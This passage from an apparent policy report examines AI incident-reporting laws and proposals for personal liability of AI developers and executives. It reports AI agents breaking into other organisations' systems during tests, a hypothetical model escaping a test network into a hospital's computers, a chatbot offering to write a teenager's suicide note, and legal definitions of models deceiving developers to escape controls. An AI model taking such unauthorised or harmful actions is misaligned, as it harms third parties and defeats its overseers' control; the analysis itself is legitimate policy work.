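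People are also less likely to report mistakes if they can't predict which ones managers will punish. Alaska Airlines promised not to discipline most employees who reported mistakes, but made an exception for a series of errors showing a general lack of care. It defined a series as "anything over one" and left managers to judge each case. An employee who had already reported one mistake would have good reason to hide another.

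New Zealand's aviation regulator tried to punish only recklessness, but carelessness was still an offence under the law. The regulator believed this made many people in aviation hesitate to report problems. A company that promises its engineers a just culture has a similar problem, because it cannot stop prosecutors from charging them or injured outsiders from suing them.

### How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

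Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have kept the intrusion secret, though it could have tried to hide its role.

Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It found the breaches by reviewing its own test runs. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

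If the person who misconfigured those tests had faced a fine or prison for carelessness, lawyers would probably have advised her not to discuss the tests in writing, and the company might have waited to publish until any investigation ended. Its engineers would have had a reason to describe a strange result as vaguely as the team lead did in the invented case. People outside the company might then have learned about the breaches later, or in less detail.

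But AI tests leave logs, so a laboratory doesn't depend on staff reporting their own mistakes as much as a hospital or control tower does. Reading the logs is like the chart review in Edmondson's study, which caught errors that staff hadn't reported. Personal liability for engineers would do less damage to reporting if companies had to keep complete logs and let independent people read them. Otherwise, managers could protect themselves by keeping fewer records or never ordering a review. They would be most tempted to do this if the law punished them only for dangers they knew about, and less tempted under a rule like the one in *Park*, which didn't require proof of knowledge.

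The companies kept disclosing incidents while regulators and politicians were investigating them, so the threat to the companies evidently didn't silence them. This doesn't show how individuals would react to a threat against themselves. The public also knows only about disclosed incidents, and nobody can count the ones that companies found and kept quiet, or never looked for.

### What current reporting laws change

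California, New York and the European Union now have reporting laws for frontier developers, though New York's takes effect only in 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
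| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Main protection for whistleblowers | Specific rules for staff who manage the most serious risks | The state's general whistleblower law | The EU's whistleblower directive |

All three laws place the duty to report on the company. Companies can be fined for concealing problems, but the fines are small compared with what a frontier developer might gain by keeping quiet. A $1 million fine would be less than OpenAI's average annual stock award per employee.

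Many incidents may also fall outside the definitions. California's law mainly covers events that kill or injure someone, or cause a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it. The invented researcher's four odd test runs would probably not count either, although aviation regulators try to collect reports of that sort of near miss. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter in one respect, since companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days.

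California protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report work by their company that they reasonably believe poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous channel. Other employees must rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. New York's general law also covers former employees and independent contractors. The EU directive goes furthest, because it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time.

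None of these laws clearly fills the gap that Bullock pointed out for disclosures to private safety groups. They mainly protect people who expose somebody else's wrongdoing, whereas the researcher who left the connection open would be reporting her own mistake. If the danger were serious enough, California law would forbid her employer to punish her for reporting it, but the employer could still dismiss her for causing it. A Danish air traffic controller who reported a comparable mistake within 72 hours would keep her job unless she could no longer do it safely.

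## What personal liability has been proposed for AI developers, and what could it change?

The reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union punish companies. Some families and the state of Florida have also sued the people who run AI companies, and several proposals would allow prison sentences for such people.

### Suits against founders and chief executives

One of the first cases began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A federal court let her product liability claims go forward in 2025, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. They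 kept the terms private, so outsiders cannot tell whether either founder paid anything himself.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faces several lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine sued him and the company in California in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, which offered to write his suicide note, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. Seven more suits naming Altman followed in November 2025.

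In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. International Business Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Under the rule in *Meyer v. Holley*, Altman would not be liable for his employees' negligence merely because he runs the company, so Florida accuses him of misconduct of his own. According to LBC, the state claims that OpenAI's documents had included warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff. The state also partly blames ChatGPT for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, for which OpenAI denies responsibility. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against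 OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office described Florida prosecutors' separate criminal investigation into the shooting as ongoing.

A federal judge sent the civil case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request but no ruling on it.

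An injunction could affect Altman more directly than damages would. OpenAI could probably reimburse him for damages, because it is incorporated in Delaware, which lets a company cover an executive who acted in good faith. He might lose that protection if a court agreed that he had shown "utter disregard for the risk to human life", as Florida alleges, but he would probably keep it if the case settled. An executive who knowingly disobeys an injunction can go to jail for contempt of court, even if no accident has happened. If a court had ordered the invented company not to release models without outside approval, its chief executive would have risked jail on the day of the release.

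Some of the suits also depend on whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability does not cover everything a company provides. In its response to three suits over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it asked the court to dismiss amended claims over the shooting (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

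By late November 2026, no court appears to have made an AI executive pay for harm caused by a model. The suits may still influence executives, who have to spend time on them and answer the accusations in public. Emergency doctors in Florida changed how they worked after a malpractice allegation, even when the patient later dropped it.

### A bill on hacking by AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same difficulty at a Senate hearing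 the day before the announcement, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

The bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against it, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Operators, the people or businesses that run agents, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that "recklessly" caused damage. It is unclear whose recklessness would count, since software has no obvious state of mind for a jury to judge. Hawley presumably means the operator's, because he had earlier written about users who deploy agents recklessly.

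The words "had reason to know" make the bill stricter than Hawley's first outline. Under that outline, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, prosecutors could charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crimes, so a company might have escaped charges by never testing for hacking. Under the announced bill, it could still be liable if the signs were obvious, so it has less reason to avoid testing.

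Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to act responsibly or "face prison time". But the provisions MeriTalk describes refer to developers and operators, so who could go to prison depends partly on who counts as a developer. If the term means only the company, developers couldn't face prison time, because a company can't be imprisoned. The bill would reach far more people than the heads of companies if the term includes everyone who works on the model.

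In the hypothetical laboratory, four test runs gave the company reason to know that its model might hack other machines. A jury would have to decide whether the remaining safeguards were reasonable without the extra two weeks of testing. The chief executive had a written hint of the problem, and the team lead knew more than he passed on. But the researcher knew the most, and her report would prove it. A law that punished every employee who knew of the danger would threaten her first, although she had asked for a delay. Congress could avoid this by limiting personal liability to people with the power to stop a release.

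The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block a developer that had committed or attempted a hacking offence, so they might not have to wait for damage. But an attempt normally requires intent, so this power might do little against a company that wanted its model to be safe but had tested it badly.

Critics object that the bill blames the wrong people. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares it to making a car manufacturer pay when a robber escapes in one of its cars. The comparison fits the hackers in that article well, since they impersonated American officials to trick AI experts, but it fits the hospital case badly, because the customer had given the model an ordinary task and nobody had told it to break in. Hawley replies that an agent is a product, and that the people who make it recklessly should be held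 responsible for the damage.

The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and RedState thought it unlikely to advance before then. Hawley or Murphy could introduce it again.

### Prison for building a banned system

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

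Anyone who tried to break or get round these prohibitions could spend up to 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An offending company would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would force it to dissolve.

These penalties apply even if no accident happens, so the invented chief executive could have gone to prison just for releasing the model without approval. The researcher might also be at risk, since the penalties apply to any "person" and she worked on the system. If the company had applied for approval, its test results might have gone to the department. Knowingly giving false information to a federal agency is already a crime, so the team lead would have had a stronger reason to describe the four runs accurately,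 though he could still have called them an artefact if he believed they were.

Researchers need to know which definition of superintelligence applies before they start work, because a mistake about it could lead to prison. The Sanders and Casar summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* instead refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet the first definition, but would find it harder to argue that they meet the second.

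Some people at AI laboratories who could face the bill's penalty support it. The Los Angeles Times quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorse the bill, though the engineer says he is not speaking for his employer. These two may be unusual. The newspaper considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Danger, gross negligence and malpractice

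Italy's Law 132 of 2025 directs the government to create offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI. Carelessness would be enough, and nobody would have to be injured, but the failure would have to create a concrete danger to life, to safety or to the security of the state. The law already punishes people who spread harmful deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI), but it gave the government twelve months from October 2025 to write the safety offences. In writing them, the government must consider how much control an accused person really had over the system.

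Under an offence like this, an Italian prosecutor could have acted when the model entered the hospital's computers, even if staff had shut it out before anyone cancelled an operation. The chief executive would be the natural defendant because he controlled the release. But the prosecutor would have to name a safety measure that the executive should have adopted. That may be easy when a company skips a test its own rules required, and very hard when researchers disagree about what the test should have been.

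Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes making companies strictly liable for harm caused by AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Weaker or narrower systems would stay under ordinary liability rules, which would give companies a reason to build those instead.

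Under Aguirre's proposal, the hypothetical company would have to pay the hospital no matter how careful it had been. The chief executive would be liable only if his decision was extremely careless. He could cite the summary's reassuring words in his defense. The hospital could respond that he refused to wait because of a rival, and a jury might side with either. The researcher and the team lead are not executives or board members, so the proposal would not increase their personal liability.

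Choi's idea of judging AI developers by the customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors, would apply to almost the opposite group. The researcher probably did what her colleagues would expect. The team lead might be liable if the accepted practice were to report every escape from a test network plainly. The chief executive made a business decision, so malpractice law might not apply to him unless a qualified person had to approve the release, as an engineer has to seal a drawing. The hospital would also have difficulty suing, because courts are often cautious about holding professionals liable to people who were never their clients.

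### Proposals aimed at the company

Other proposals would impose little liability on individuals. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would classify AI systems as products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. This would weaken OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT is not a product. Claimants would still have to show that a lack of reasonable care caused the harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill. Hawley's GUARD Act goes further by adding criminal penalties, but only for companies whose chatbots sexually exploit children or encourage them to harm themselves or others. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley reports that a Senate committee has approved it.

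Weil would combine strict liability for companies with compulsory insurance. The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July 2026, for state legislatures to copy, that also relies on strict liability. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for a catastrophe, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
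- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

The hospital would probably gain nothing from this bill. It lost $30 million, and a court might not count three days of cancelled operations at one hospital as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital could still sue for negligence, because the bill preserves existing claims. The bill would matter far more if the same model had broken into every hospital in a state.

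The bill is mainly about companies, but it could also make executives liable. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training, testing or release. The hypothetical chief executive seems to fit this definition, though an ordinary board member would not. He could therefore owe damages without having been careless. Read literally, the definition might even include the researcher, since it also covers people whom the company controls in this way. A court would more likely apply those words to subsidiaries, and a state copying the bill could easily exclude researchers explicitly.

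The bill also voids contracts that make somebody else cover a developer's liability. This addresses a complaint by Dickinson Wright that a major AI provider now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The clause would not stop a company from reimbursing its chief executive if both count as developers. The bill does not mention insurance, but an insurer also promises to cover somebody else's losses, so the clause could void an insurance policy if courts read it literally. That would defeat much of the purpose, since victims of a catastrophe could collect only from the company's own money.

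Liability can also be shared between developers. Under the model bill, a victim could collect full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model, and that developer could then recover part of the money from the others. A laboratory that released a model for anyone to download could be liable for harm caused by models others built from it over the next five years. Some laboratories would probably stop releasing their models for download.

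A broader version would make the whole industry contribute to every large accident, as American nuclear operators do when a loss exceeds the responsible operator's insurance. This would raise more money for victims and give each company a reason to watch its rivals. But it could weaken the incentive to be careful. If five companies split the hospital's $30 million equally, the careless one would pay only $6 million. It would pay the same amount if a rival caused the accident, so the payment would give it no reason to let the rival go first.

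Slabe would instead make a company criminally liable for failing to prevent harm. British law already does this for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit it, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. In an AI version, prosecutors would not have to work out whether the researcher, the team lead or the chief executive was at fault. The company would have to show that its process for deciding on releases was adequate, and the disagreement over two more weeks of testing would be important evidence.

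OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect frontier developers from liability for very large harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The best argument for the bill is that no company can insure itself against an unlimited catastrophe, and that a clear rule would reward openness without protecting recklessness. But a careless developer could be liable for an accident that killed 99 people and not for one that killed 100. The bill would remove the financial threat at almost exactly the level of harm where the Future of Life Institute wants liability to be strictest. The hospital's claim would be far too small for the protection to apply.

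The table compares the proposals that would create or extend liability.

| Proposal | Who is liable | Fault required | Must harm come first? | Can an insurer or employer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators; employees if they count as developers | For developers, no reasonable safeguards despite reason to know of the danger | Probably, except for court orders | Damages, but not prison |
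| Sanders–Casar bill | Any person or company | Trying to break or get round the ban or pause | No | Not prison |
| Italy's law | People and companies, according to their control | Intent or negligence | No, but there must be concrete danger | Not prison, if the government chooses it |
| Aguirre | Companies, executives and board members | None for companies; gross negligence or worse for individuals | Yes for damages | Most damages, but not prison |
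| Choi | Individual developers and their employers | Departure from professional practice | Yes | Yes |
| Weil | Companies | None | Yes | Yes, and he would require insurance |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Companies and those who manage them day to day | None | Yes, on a very large scale | Unclear |
| Slabe | Companies | Failure to prevent harm | Yes | Usually not, for criminal fines |

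### Executives with little to lose

Giorgos Tsetis, who founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, argues for personal liability in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He says AI leaders stand to make billions from decisions whose dangers fall on everyone else. He remembers lying awake over the safety of his own products. His staff had a checklist of what to test, but being personally liable made him worry about what was missing from it. His investments in Anthropic and xAI could lose value if the law he wants slowed those companies down, so he isn't arguing for his own short-term financial interest.

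A critic could answer that the inequality is a reason to make companies pay more, because an executive with a large shareholding would also lose money if the company had to cover all the harm it caused. That argument works when the company can afford the damage, but it is much weaker when the damage exceeds the company's wealth or the executive has already sold his shares. Dick Fuld, for example, had sold many of his before Lehman Brothers collapsed.

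Tsetis would punish only leaders who knew of serious risks and released a system anyway, ignored or underfunded their safety teams, or hid problems. This is fairer than punishing every failure, but weaker than the law that applied to his own industry, supplements. Under that same law, John Park's prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents in his warehouse. A rule based mainly on knowledge might not have kept Tsetis awake as often. It would also give executives a reason to prefer summaries like the one in the invented case.

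### Who made the decision

Hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, and a fair court could struggle to decide which of them caused a failure. The easiest person to blame might be a tester whose name is on a report or a famous chief executive who never saw the report. Slabe avoids this problem by proposing to prosecute the company, Italy's law bases liability on who had control, and Aguirre would limit personal liability to the people at the top of the company.

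None of these proposals requires a company to name the responsible manager before anything goes wrong, as Britain's Senior Managers Regime does, though most could easily add this requirement. In the invented laboratory, an executive who had to certify that the company had investigated every escape from the test network would have had no good reason to accept a vague summary.

Naming one person can still be unfair if the company gives that person too little time or too few staff. A law could reduce the unfairness by accepting proof that the manager had objected in writing or tried to stop the release. The researcher in the invented case would have such proof.

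### Researchers who might leave

Liability could also drive away capable people, especially those who already take danger seriously. Company directors turn down board seats because they fear lawsuits, and many security officers now ask for insurance before accepting a job. If careful candidates refuse jobs that require them to certify AI models, companies may hire less careful people instead.

Higher pay could solve part of the problem. Suppose a safety manager thinks she has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a conviction that would be as bad for her as losing $20 million. She would need about $20,000 more a year to accept that risk, or somewhat more if she dislikes uncertainty. That is small compared with the $555,000 salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. But if she thinks the chance is 1 in 20, she would need $1 million more a year. Clear rules and a reliable defence for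 people who report problems would help keep good staff, because staff would be less likely to overestimate the risk.

The effect also depends on who is liable. The Sanders–Casar bill could frighten a junior researcher who wants to study dangerous systems to make them safer. Aguirre's proposal would not add to her liability, and most of the executives it covers have far more power and money than she does. Evidence from California's chemistry laboratories and from research on dangerous pathogens gives some reason to doubt that many researchers would leave, although neither group faced exactly these penalties.

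### Rivals in other countries

Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worry more about China. At the hearing on Hawley's proposal, both stressed that America had to stay competitive in AI, according to Roll Call. RedState adds that heavy penalties this early could have a chilling effect. If American executives slow down and Chinese ones do not, the more dangerous laboratories might take the lead.

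Legislators can reach some foreign developers by applying a law to everyone who serves their market. The Future of Life Institute bill covers models that people can use from within the state, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company with American customers or property would risk losing them, but an American court could not easily collect from a company with neither, or imprison an executive who never visited the country. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements, which could take years to negotiate and might be hard to enforce.

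The harm from this gap depends on the foreign rival. In the racing models, penalties that didn't apply to one competitor could still lower the total risk if that competitor also feared an accident, but they did little if it expected others to bear the harm. The objection is more convincing against a long pause than against a rule that delays a company by two weeks. An American company with a lead of several months is unlikely to lose it through a short delay to investigate four strange test runs. If the lead is only days, the senators' objection is stronger, and so is the concern that both sides will skip the test.

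The same problem could arise between American states, with companies in lenient states undercutting more careful rivals elsewhere. President Trump's administration wants one light national standard instead of many state laws, according to Hindustan Times. A national law would prevent the undercutting, but if it set a low standard and overrode stricter state laws, it could remove the liability that Florida is trying to enforce.

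### Catastrophes that no court could repair

A prison sentence is useless after a disaster that destroys the courts or kills the person who caused it. Damages become inadequate in much smaller disasters, because even the richest company could not pay for millions of deaths. An executive who believes his model will either succeed or end civilisation has no reason to fear a trial.

Weil's answer is to charge companies for the catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals the risk. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident like the hospital's, which costs $30 million. It also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm, for which nobody will ever pay. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the company take account of it, a court could add punitive damages to the hospital's award:

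extra damages = $10 million ÷ 1% = $1 billion

The company would then expect to pay 1 per cent of $1.03 billion, or $10.3 million, which equals the total expected harm from both kinds of accident.

This works only if small accidents come first and reveal something about the risk of a large one. Juries would also have to estimate a tiny probability with almost no data. If their estimate were ten times lower or higher, the extra damages would be $100 million or $10 billion instead of $1 billion. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, so they would have to change the rules to impose them on a company that had merely taken an unusual risk. Critics fear that a billion-dollar penalty would make companies hide the small accidents.

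Personal liability has to apply before a model causes harm, while courts can still enforce it. Prosecutors could then punish an executive for releasing a model without approval or for hiding a test result. The Sanders–Casar bill and Italy's planned offences both allow for this, though the bill depends on a regulator that does not exist and the offences depend on safety measures that researchers have yet to agree on. In the invented laboratory, a much narrower rule would have been enough to stop the release. It would only have needed to require an independent explanation of any escape from the test network before customers could use the model.
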